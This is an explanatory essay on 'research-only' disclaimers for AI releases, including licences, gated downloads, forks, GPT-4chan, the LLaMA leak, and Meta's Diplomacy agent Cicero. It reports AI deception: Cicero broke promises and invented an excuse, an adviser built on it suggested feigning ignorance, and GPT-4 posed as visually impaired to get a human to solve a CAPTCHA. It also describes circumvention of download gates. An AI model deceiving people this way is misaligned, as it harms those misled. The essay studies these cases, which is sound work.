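# Research-only disclaimers on released AI agents, code and model weights

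## What does "for research only" mean when an AI system is released?

A research-only disclaimer is a developer's statement that an AI system is for research. Some disclaimers are licence terms that a developer could try to enforce in court, and others are a single sentence on a web page. Developers attach them to language models, image generators, speech software and AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal. The disclaimers matter most when a system could do damage outside the laboratory. One example is an agent capable of deception, which here means behaviour that regularly produces false beliefs in people and serves the agent's goal, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

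Releasing an AI system "for research only" appeals to developers because they can let other researchers check their work and build on it while stating publicly that nobody should use it for anything else. Whether that statement restricts anyone depends on its form and on what the developer released.

### What a developer can release, and what it can take back

Developers can publish the parts of an AI system separately. The code is ordinary software that trains the model, runs it or connects it to other tools. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that make the model work, and anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model. The training data is the text, images or other records that the model learned from. A written method, usually a technical paper, may be detailed enough for a competent group to rebuild the system. A hosted service runs the model on the developer's own machines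 and gives people its answers without giving them a copy of any part.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever its licence permits. Such releases are often partial. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but not the code for training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these models typically do not count as open source because the training code is missing and the licence is restrictive. Developers also sometimes withhold a model's weights but publish the training method. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) listed training code and technical papers among the "components for replication" and warned that people can adapt these to malicious ends.

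A developer keeps control only of the hosted service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit how fast anyone sends requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. A developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the file, which would make it harder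 to find, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

Code is no easier to recall. GitHub, which hosts most public code, lets users fork a repository (a project's folder of files), which means making a separate copy of it. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*, deleting a public repository leaves its public forks in place, and the oldest active fork becomes the new parent of the rest. The forks also stay public if the owner makes the original private. Published data spreads by copying in the same way, and people who have read a paper still know its method after the author withdraws it.

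Some developers try to keep control of a system for a while before releasing it fully. In a staged release, a developer publishes successively stronger versions and watches for misuse in between. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Structured access lets chosen people use a system through a controlled service without getting a copy. Both approaches depend on the unreleased weights staying private. In 2022, Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, but according to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

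### The forms of disclaimer, from weakest to strongest

The loosest form of the disclaimer is a researcher telling a reporter that the system is a research project. Someone who downloads the system a year later may never have seen the article, and someone who did see it faces no consequences for using the system for other purposes.

An "intended use" line on a model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model, is addressed a little more directly to anyone deciding whether to use the model. The card for Meta's translation model reads: "NLLB-200 is a research model and is not released for production deployment." *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) likens restrictions of this kind to the cautions about "off-label" use of medicines. The comparison suggests more accountability than the card provides, because a doctor who prescribes off-label answers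 to a professional body, while the card itself doesn't make a company answerable to anyone for deploying a research model against its advice.

A warning in a repository usually sits in the README, the file that visitors to the project see first. It is meant for programmers, who see it at about the time they install the software, so they are less likely to miss it than a remark in a newspaper. The warning also stays in any fork of the project until the fork's owner removes it. But the README is normally separate from the licence, and unless the licence refers to it, a programmer who ignores the warning probably hasn't broken any term.

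Licences work differently, because they grant permission on conditions and apply to everyone who copies or uses the material. A non-commercial licence permits copying and use, but not for commercial gain. A behavioural-use licence permits use in general but forbids listed purposes. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued for this kind of licence as a way to make conditions on the use of code and models legally enforceable. The owner can, at least in principle, sue anyone who breaches a condition. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a tool that measures how deep a model's refusals of dangerous biological requests go, was released under the Hippocratic License for this reason. That licence ties use to human-rights standards and provides a civil remedy for violations. The tool's developers worried that a researcher might fork it and use its scores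 to find phrasings that get past the refusals. Under the common permissive licences, MIT and Apache, that person would face no licence-based sanction.

Neither a non-commercial licence nor a behavioural-use licence quite limits use to research. A hobbyist who sets an agent loose on a public forum for fun may comply with the first, and a company that sells the agent may comply with the second if it avoids the forbidden purposes. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face have behavioural-use licences and 61.5% have open-source licences. Those shares presumably exclude unlicensed models, because the scan of about 2.9 million models in RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* found no licence on almost 70% of them. For most models, then, the only guidance on permitted use is the text on the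 model's page, if there is any.

The strongest form is the gated download, in which named users must apply or accept terms before they receive a copy. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the user logs in, shares a username and email address with the model's authors, and fills in whatever else they ask for. The sample form includes a checkbox for "I agree to use this model for non-commercial use ONLY". Approval is automatic by default, so anyone who submits the form gets the files at once. Authors can switch to manual approval, and Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions for Llama tell applicants to accept the licence and then wait up to a few days for a review. Authors can also block a user at any time without notice, which stops further downloads but doesn't remove files the user already has. Solaiman judged gates on downloadable systems technically unreliable, because researchers share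 files within their circles and the developer cannot see it, but still counted them as a barrier.

Regulation can give developers reasons to include or omit a research-only disclaimer that are unrelated to restraining users. The European Union's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a licence that restricts a model to research does not qualify as open source, so a developer who writes "research only" into the licence loses the exemption. The Act also excludes systems that developers build and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Researchers may not be able to rely fully on this exclusion. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points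 out that the drafters did not account for researchers publishing systems on GitHub and Hugging Face alongside papers.

### A repository that contradicts itself

Suppose a university group builds an agent called Harbour, which haggles over prices by email and has learned to bluff. The group puts it on GitHub with the line "For research only. Do not use Harbour in real negotiations." in the README. It releases Harbour under the MIT licence, as it does with all its projects.

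A used-car dealer finds Harbour and uses it on customers, which the group asked people not to do in the README. But the licence lets the dealer "deal in the Software without restriction". Under the text in Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, this includes using the software and selling copies, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the permission notice. The dealer therefore has the stronger argument, at least on the text.

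The group's position gets worse when the dealer's nephew forks Harbour, tidies it up and deletes the README but keeps the licence file, as the licence requires. Everyone who downloads his version receives the permission without seeing the warning. Real releases contain the same conflict. For example, the page for a re-uploaded copy of *VibeVoice*, Microsoft's speech model, limits use to research and also cites the MIT licence.

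### Four ways a disclaimer could restrain anyone

A research-only disclaimer in a README does not stop a program from running, so it can change what people do only through the threat of legal action, removal by hosting platforms, professional norms or added effort.

A legal threat deters would-be users when they expect a lawsuit or a takedown notice. It requires a binding term and an owner who notices the breach and cares enough to act. It probably deters a company with assets more than an anonymous user. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reported no known case of a model creator going to court over responsible-use terms.

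Hosting platforms can act faster than courts. Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face, on ethical as well as legal grounds, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a public discussion. A disclaimer helps by giving the platform a stated purpose to cite. However, users can move removed models to other platforms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users organised to archive the models and uploaded them again elsewhere.

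Professional norms restrain people who care what colleagues and reviewers think. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) tells researchers that anything they derive from research-access data should not go into the real world except as a research prototype. A conference checklist, reproduced in *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025), asks authors what safeguards, such as usage guidelines, they have put around models with a high risk of misuse. An author can therefore meet this norm by writing a disclaimer. The norm puts pressure on whoever releases the model but not on whoever downloads it. Researchers also disagree about the duty. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of those working on language technology thought professionals should be responsible for later misuse of a system they had released.

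Extra effort can deter people whether or not they agree to a restriction. A form, a wait for approval or a missing component will put off the merely curious, though not someone with a reason and a week to spare. Developers can add this effort only by restricting access or withholding something, because a "research only" statement alone adds none.

Three of the four were involved when Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube following, released GPT-4chan in June 2022. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, Kilcher further trained an open language model on posts from a notoriously racist board on the forum 4chan. Bots running the model then posed as humans on that board and wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face with a model card that "strongly recommended" against deploying it in the real world without strict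 limits.

The warning's first effect was to keep the model online. In *Decision to Post*, a thread that the user KCramer opened on the model's page, Hugging Face's chief executive explained that the company had decided not to remove the model, on the conditions that its card and Kilcher's video clearly warned about it and that the tool for trying it in a browser was off. Criticism continued. Hugging Face rushed out its gating feature and applied it to the model, then disabled access altogether, with a notice that cited the model's "research scope". By then people had downloaded it over 1,400 times, and one of them had put a copy on the Internet Archive. Hundreds of researchers later signed a statement condemning the deployment. Because copies were already out, these responses mainly made the model slightly harder to find for people who had not yet downloaded it.

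### Obedience, harm and difference

Judging a case like this requires asking separately whether the people who got the system obeyed the research-only term, whether harm followed, and whether the same use would have happened without the release.

Kilcher's critics and defenders tended to conflate these questions. In the thread, Kilcher demanded a concrete instance of harm from the model's availability that would not have been possible with existing models such as GPT-2, "or a simple database of swear words". This combined the second question, whether the release caused harm, with the third, whether existing tools could have caused the same harm. The Gradient replied that GPT-4chan came already tuned for hate speech and so saved a malicious user work, which is a fair answer to the third question but leaves the second open. The magazine also considered the 1,400 downloads plainly not the work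 of academics. Perhaps so, but a download count does not show what anyone did with the file. The 30,000 posts, the best-documented part of the affair, came from the developer's own bots, so they are no evidence about whether downstream users heeded the model card.

Whether people comply with a research-only term, whether they cause harm, and whether the disclaimer changed their behavior are separate questions. A hobbyist may break the term without hurting anyone, while a researcher may comply and still do harm by running an experiment on people who never agreed to it. Compliance is also weak evidence that the disclaimer changed anyone's behavior, since it may only mean that nobody wanted to use the system for anything else.

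The third question concerns what the field calls marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. It is the hardest of the three to answer, because it depends on what would have happened if the developer had not released the system. The evidence has to come from what else was available at the time, how good it was and how much work the release saved. Suppose the car dealer could have bought an equally good bluffing agent elsewhere. The dealer would still have ignored the README and the customers would still have overpaid, but they would have overpaid without Harbour's release too.

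## What became of Cicero, Meta's negotiating agent, after its release?

Cicero is the closest real counterpart to the imaginary Harbour. Meta built the agent to play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. It negotiates with people in ordinary English and has misled some of them. Meta released the code in November 2022 and offered the weights on request, so people have had four years to find other uses for it.

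### How Cicero plays

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and whoever holds 18 wins outright. Before each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders for armies and fleets simultaneously. Equal forces block each other, so taking a region usually requires support from a neighbour's unit. Agreements aren't binding, so a neighbour who has promised support may attack instead, and the victim finds out only when the orders are revealed.

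*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero as a language model joined to a planning program. The language model is small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and the team trained it further on the 12.9 million messages that people had exchanged in 40,408 online games.

Cicero begins a turn by predicting what every player will do. It bases its initial predictions on what people usually did in similar positions after similar messages. Relying on imitation alone would make it easy to deceive, and Meta's *CICERO* (2022), a technical post that accompanied the release, gives an example. A player writes to Cicero, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the training games, people wrote such things only after a real agreement, so an agent that only imitated them might leave Paris even though it had agreed to nothing.

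A planning algorithm called piKL corrects for this. It treats each player as choosing a policy π, meaning a set of probabilities over possible moves, that maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the value the player can expect from policy π, given how the others play. The policy τ is the human-like one from the imitation step, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. The larger λ is, the more the predicted player follows human habit rather than seeking advantage. The algorithm repeatedly revises its predictions for the players until the predictions settle.

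Cicero then plans its own move as the best reply to these predictions. It again weighs expected value against consistency with the conversation, but with a smaller λ for itself than for the other players. In effect, it predicts that they will stick to what they discussed more closely than it does.

Cicero turns the plan into what the team calls an intent, which pairs the move it currently plans to make with a move for the player it is about to message. To choose the other player's move, Cicero considers those the player seems likely to make or would gain from, and picks the one that is best for Cicero. The language model then writes candidate messages that fit the intent. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

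Filters then discard bad candidate messages. A set of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense. Another filter removes messages that don't match the intent, and a third removes messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for instance by warning a neighbour of an attack. Cicero recalculates its intent every time it sends or receives a message. When the negotiating time runs out, it acts on its latest intent.

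Between August and October 2022, the team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the human players. An even split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, and the team suspects that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

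The site told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Cicero's opponents learned only after the research had ended that they had played against a machine. No message during play suggested that any of them had noticed. As with GPT-4chan, the developers themselves ran a large deployment on people who didn't know about it.

### An honest player that broke promises

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", which would be remarkable in a game where people routinely lie. To encourage honesty, they had the model that labelled the training messages with intents learn only from games in which the players seemed to be telling the truth, and they had Cicero write its messages from the move it planned to make.

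Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the records of Cicero's games and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. In another exchange, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. When a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it explained its absence by telling a human player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

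Mike Lewis, a member of the Meta team, had already offered an explanation for apparent betrayals in 2022, when he wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. By this account, Cicero's messages match its plans at the time, but those plans sometimes change. The design makes that plausible for many broken promises, because any new message can alter the plan. Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, where Cicero had arranged the attack with Germany before it offered England protection.

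They are probably right about that game, though Cicero may not have planned a lie in advance. Its honesty mechanism was narrower than the public description suggests. The planner supplied intents, the moves that messages were meant to match, only for the current turn. Intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, who often break their word. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the intent caught 65% of them. An excuse about a girlfriend doesn't concern any move on the board, so there was no intent to check it against.

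The filter on expected score matters more here than what Cicero meant. It was built to remove messages like a truthful warning to England, which would have hurt the attack, but it could let through a false reassurance that would have helped. Since deception in the behavioural sense requires no intent to deceive, a system with that filter can deceive even when each message starts from an honest plan. The examples don't show how regularly this happened, because Park and colleagues chose them for being striking.

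### Strong moves and weak persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a second group of researchers, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), ran 24 games totaling more than 200 player-hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The people knew they were playing against a machine. Before each negotiation they entered their intended moves, and they marked every message they sent or received as a lie or the truth. The researchers' software then translated messages into the moves they proposed or promised and compared these with the moves players made.

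Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. The scores by country are better evidence of its strength. In each of the seven countries, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than the people who played that country. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 and they averaged 1.0.

Cicero's messages had little effect on its results. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the researchers let some copies talk and kept the others silent. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, an effect they could not distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero may respond to talk differently from people. But when Cicero tried to talk people into a move they had not planned, it succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when people tried to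 persuade one another. In an interview for *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage."

By this count, Cicero broke commitments less often than its opponents did. The software found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, against 1.5% of people's messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. These rates are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also couldn't detect a false offer of friendship that involved no particular move.

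The players had the opposite impression, taking 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, twice the rate for messages from people. But they were poor judges. They correctly spotted only five of one another's lies, and a message that makes no sense in context is easily mistaken for a dishonest one. Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" is therefore fair by the standard of the average Diplomacy player. The game records still show betrayals, though, and a broken promise may be more dangerous when it comes from a player who usually keeps them.

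### What Meta released, and how the gate fared

Meta released Cicero's parts on different terms. It put the code on GitHub under the permissive MIT licence, apart from one folder. The weights had a non-commercial licence, and on its page about the game Meta invited readers to download the code and "request access to the model to build responsibly upon our work." Researchers who wanted the human games had to submit a proposal. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) stated in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that, for privacy reasons, they would not publicly release the messages, which might contain personal conversations.

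None of this confined the agent to research in any binding way. Answering questions on Reddit that December as MetaAI_Official, Meta's team said the company had no plans to host Cicero for the public "since this is a research effort." The team added in the same answer that people could host it themselves with the published code and model files.

For a while, the request procedure controlled access to Cicero. In *Requesting Key for Cicero?*, a thread on the forum of webDiplomacy, the site where Cicero had played, a member who had joined in December 2022 reported manually requesting the model key from Meta. The member wanted to try the agent and planned to run a private copy if the site would not allow it in. Running it on webDiplomacy required a separate key from the site, which could therefore still restrict Cicero's play there after Meta had handed over the files. A regular warned that the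 moderators might want "more of a plan than merely playing around with it."

Anyone who finds the password online can now get the weights without requesting access, as long as the server still offers the files. The GitHub account ALLAN-DIP has a fork of the repository, and its README, *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, contains the password in plain text, next to the command that downloads and decrypts the model files. It is unclear from the README who first published the password or when. The fork's owners archived it in March 2026, which makes it read-only but leaves the page up.

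Even if the password had been kept secret, the non-commercial licence would have allowed an approved researcher to copy the weights and give them to someone Meta had never heard of. Requiring a password might have let Meta see who first asked for the weights, but the licence gave it no control over who received copies later.

Meta kept more control of the human games. The fork contains none of them, so the code for training on them is of limited use, according to its README. The trained weights make up for much of this, because someone with enough computing power could use them to repeat the later stage of training, in which the agent learns by playing against itself, without any human games. The README's example command specifies 256 graphics processors.

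Openness also let outsiders check Meta's claim about Cicero's honesty. Meta published records of Cicero's games, including the conversations of players who had agreed to their release. If Meta had published only the paper, Park and colleagues would have had much less evidence.

### From better assistants to "purely a research project"

In *CICERO*, the announcement on its news site, Meta suggested that the technology "could one day lead to more intelligent assistants in the physical and virtual worlds," which might hold long conversations to teach someone a new skill. In its technical post, Meta also raised the possibility of video-game characters that understand a player's motives and adapt to them. Meta noted in both posts that Cicero itself could only play Diplomacy.

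Brown and colleagues were more cautious in the paper's supplement, where they wrote that the same control over dialogue could help with teaching someone or with "defrauding a conversational partner of money". They wanted more research into safeguards, such as detecting machine-written text and requiring bots to identify themselves, before anyone deployed the technology in the real world. The warning was sensible, but it appeared in neither licence.

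In May 2024 the journal *Patterns* published the paper by Park and colleagues, and a reporter asked Meta about it. According to Ahmed's report for Agence France-Presse, *AI systems are already deceiving us*, Meta did not contest the findings about deception. The company described Cicero as "purely a research project" with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no current plans to use the research, or anything learned from it, in its products.

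Meta's statements from 2022 and 2024 don't strictly contradict each other. A company can hope that research will lead somewhere without having a product in mind, and Meta had already called Cicero a research effort in 2022. But the emphasis had changed a great deal. In 2022 the lessons of Cicero were supposed to reach assistants, and by 2024 Meta denied any plan to use even those lessons. The later statement was also a loose disclaimer, made to a reporter 18 months after the code came out. It covered only Meta's own plans and placed no limit on anyone else.

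### Who reused Cicero, and who paid

The best-documented reuse of Cicero is by the researchers who ran the 24 games, a group led from the University of Maryland with colleagues at Princeton, the University of Sydney and the University of Southern California. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much of this work.

The name of the GitHub account is further evidence of this. The University of Maryland's *ALLAN* page describes a DARPA-funded project to build agents that negotiate in natural language and to collect examples of deception in online conversations. The project belonged to a DARPA programme called SHADE (Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement). *Game Night*, Cunningham's article from the Texas computing centre that supported the programme, reported that seven teams built Diplomacy-playing bots over 18 months. Justin Drake,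 a researcher at the centre, listed "negotiation, coercion, and alliance formation" among the activities the agents were supposed to take part in.

The 2024 study of Cicero acknowledges two DARPA agreements. One of them also funded two later projects, whose papers identify it as an award under FACT. In *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions*, DARPA describes FACT as an effort to stop people from trusting AI systems too readily by pausing conversations when the user should think again.

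The first of these projects, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), turned Cicero into Pholus, an adviser that watches a game and suggests moves and messages to a human player without taking part. Over twelve games with 41 players, complete beginners accepted about a third of its suggested moves and 6% of its suggested messages. With both kinds of advice, they could hold their own against experienced players.

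Some of the advice was deceptive. In one game, a player running Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. Pholus proposed replies that feigned ignorance, including "I thought you were lying". The player ignored them and got help from Turkey instead. The proposed replies are a small example of Cicero's deceptive behavior reaching a person through a tool built for a different purpose.

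The other project used Cicero to catch liars. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, took the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player, and applied it to proposals that one person makes to another. Let R be the value to the recipient and S the value to the sender. In each bracket the recipient's choice comes first and the sender's second:

- Bait = R(follow, keep word) − R(own plan, keep word). This is what the recipient would gain from an honest deal.
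- Switch = R(follow, keep word) − R(follow, betray). This is what the recipient would lose if the sender cheated.
- Edge = S(follow, betray) − S(own plan, betray). This is what the sender would gain by getting the recipient to go along before cheating.

When all three are high, the offer may be too good to be true. A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which were lies, it flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly. It missed about three quarters of the lies, mostly because they contained no explicit proposal. Llama 3.1, a general language model that the researchers tested for comparison, caught more than half of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. The researchers acknowledge that work on detecting deception may also help future systems hide it.

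All of this seems to be within the terms. Non-commercial licences are meant for uses like university research, and the MIT licence on the code is less restrictive. Neither licence rules out funding from a defence agency. Meta had not limited use to civilian research, though some readers may take "research" to mean that. According to the 2024 paper's acknowledgements, Meta gave the group access to more than 40,000 human games, and Mike Lewis gave advice.

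It's harder to say how much the release changed. DARPA was paying several teams to build bots for the same game, so research on machine negotiation would have continued without Cicero. Jordan Boyd-Graber defended the Maryland project, which he led, to Cunningham on similar grounds: "If we're not doing it, other people will." But outsiders could not have tested Meta's own agent without access to it, and both later tools depended on its trained parts. The release made the most visible difference to people who studied deception or tried to protect others from it.

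### Why no harmful reuse has come to light

There is no documented case of anyone using Cicero's code or weights to defraud or manipulate people outside a game. Private copies leave few traces, so it may have happened unnoticed, but a successful fraud built on such a well-known system would probably have attracted attention in the four years since its release.

Meta's terms are an unlikely reason. The MIT licence doesn't forbid using the code to deceive, and a fraudster would hardly have worried about a non-commercial licence on the weights. The request procedure may have put off some casual users before the password became public, but there is no sign that it turned away anyone with a harmful plan.

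A better explanation is that almost every part of Cicero is specific to Diplomacy. Its intents are orders to armies and fleets, and its value estimates concern supply centres. To make it negotiate car sales, someone would have to define the possible deals, collect many negotiations with their outcomes, and retrain both the planner and the language model. The released weights would save them little of this work. The advantage that Wongkamjan and colleagues measured also came from Cicero's moves, which are useless outside the game, and Cicero was less persuasive than an ordinary player.

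The cost of running the agent probably mattered less. Gu and colleagues ran Pholus on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, because it needed more than 35 gigabytes of graphics memory. Most home computers have less, and they saw this requirement as an obstacle for players and researchers. But anyone can rent a machine with an A100 by the hour, so the cost would not stop a criminal who expected to make money.

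General language models then gave anyone who wanted a machine to deceive people in conversation an easier starting point than Cicero, which removed most of the remaining temptation to misuse it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after Cicero. Park and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment to get a person to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it. GPT-4 did this without Cicero's training on millions of messages from a board game.

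## How did research-only model weights reach other users?

Few people outside research had any use for Cicero, so few had reason to break its terms. Meta's LLaMA and Microsoft's VibeVoice had far more potential users. Meta offered LLaMA, a general language model, only to approved researchers in early 2023. Microsoft made its speech generator, VibeVoice, available to everyone in 2025, with a statement limiting it to research. Within two weeks of each release, copies were circulating outside the developer's control.

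### LLaMA's week behind the gate

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company chose a non-commercial research licence to "prevent misuse" and would decide case by case on applications from academics and from people in government, civil society and industry laboratories. Downloading the model required human approval, so on paper the controls were about as strong as they get for a research-only release.

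Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let people copy and modify the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". The permission was personal and ended automatically if the licensee broke any term. The agreement also prohibited military use, biometric processing and surveillance, including research on surveillance.

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted the model on 4chan as a torrent. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so no single host can take it down. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with an official copy and told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*). Meta would not discuss where the leak came from. Joelle Pineau, who ran its AI research, acknowledged only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

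LLaMA predicted the next word of a text, and nobody had yet trained it to answer questions or follow instructions, so people who had the files did not have a chatbot. Running the model took some skill and expensive hardware, although the 13-billion-parameter version fitted on a single data-centre processor that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint" on using the model. She also worried that leaks would make companies less willing to share models with academics.

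Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In one of these requests, a public copyright notice sent to GitHub on 20 March, a firm acting for Meta (2023) alleged that a repository called llama-dl hosted the model or helped people download it. The firm had looked at what it called a representative number of forks and alleged that most or all of them infringed too. GitHub then applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

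The notice also took down the forks, which a deletion would not have done. It worked because Meta could claim that nobody had permission to distribute the files. But the notice came 17 days after the leak and did not affect the torrent.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

By then a group at Stanford had made LLaMA much easier to use. On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described how the group had turned the smallest LLaMA model into one that followed instructions. They gave 175 human-written examples of instructions and answers to text-davinci-003, a commercial model from OpenAI, and had it generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight rented processors, which cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the students who had built Alpaca preferred its answer 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The test was small and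 the judges had a stake in the result, but it suggested that a raw model could now be turned into a usable assistant cheaply.

The Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because the model inherited Meta's non-commercial licence for LLaMA, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and the group thought its own safety measures were inadequate. It held back the weights and asked Meta for guidance. The group's public demonstration had a content filter and a watermark, but the group soon took it offline, citing hosting costs and the weakness of the filter.

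Taori and colleagues published the training data, code and recipe because they thought the recipe was so simple that releasing the data and code with it added little risk. They also admitted that people could get around the filter and the watermark by training their own version. Anyone with the leaked weights and about $100 could do this, because Stanford had already paid for the data.

The group eventually found a way to share Alpaca's weights without handing out Meta's. Suppose W is the list of numbers that makes up LLaMA and W′ is the list after further training. The developer publishes only the difference,

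Δ = W′ − W

and the user adds Δ to a copy of LLaMA to get W′. Without LLaMA, Δ is useless. Stanford released Alpaca's difference under a non-commercial licence. LMSYS, an academic research group, did the same with Vicuna, a chatbot it announced on 30 March. Its software page, FastChat, explained that the first Vicuna came as "delta weights to comply with the LLaMA model license".

This is evidence that a research licence can influence people. Both groups took trouble to respect it, as one would expect of named academics who wanted good relations with Meta. Their workaround complied with the terms but did little to keep their models among approved researchers, because the leaked copy was identical to the official one and the addition worked equally well for someone who had never applied to Meta.

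### The senators' letter and Llama 2

In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread widely, given how little it had done to prevent this. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting people use the model through a service instead. They also asked for records of any takedown notices.

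The letter made a stronger case that misuse was foreseeable than that harm had occurred. The senators pointed out that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused, but they named no fraud in which anyone had used LLaMA. Their examples of actual use were a project that wrote Tinder profiles and messages, and the Alpaca demonstration, which Stanford had shut down. They conceded that the full extent of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

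The release more plausibly changed what people could do. According to Taori and colleagues, academics had no easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 before LLaMA. The leak gave everyone else access too. But the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, observed in March 2023 that people kept predicting a wave of malicious use of language models and that there didn't seem to be any documented cases.

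Meta then loosened its terms, releasing Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 for commercial as well as research use. Fortune (2023) noted two remaining restrictions. Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence from Meta, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other language models. The first restriction affected only a handful of Meta's largest competitors.

A start-up that built a product on the leaked LLaMA in March would have broken the licence. By July it could lawfully use Meta's newer model, Llama 2. The leak therefore gave ordinary commercial users access about four and a half months earlier, assuming that Meta would have released Llama 2 on the same terms anyway. LMSYS also moved to Llama 2, which is listed as the base model for its *vicuna 7b v1.5*, and the Llama 2 licence replaced the old research-only one.

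### A Chinese military model built on LLaMA

When Meta began allowing commercial use of Llama, it kept its ban on military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The others came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

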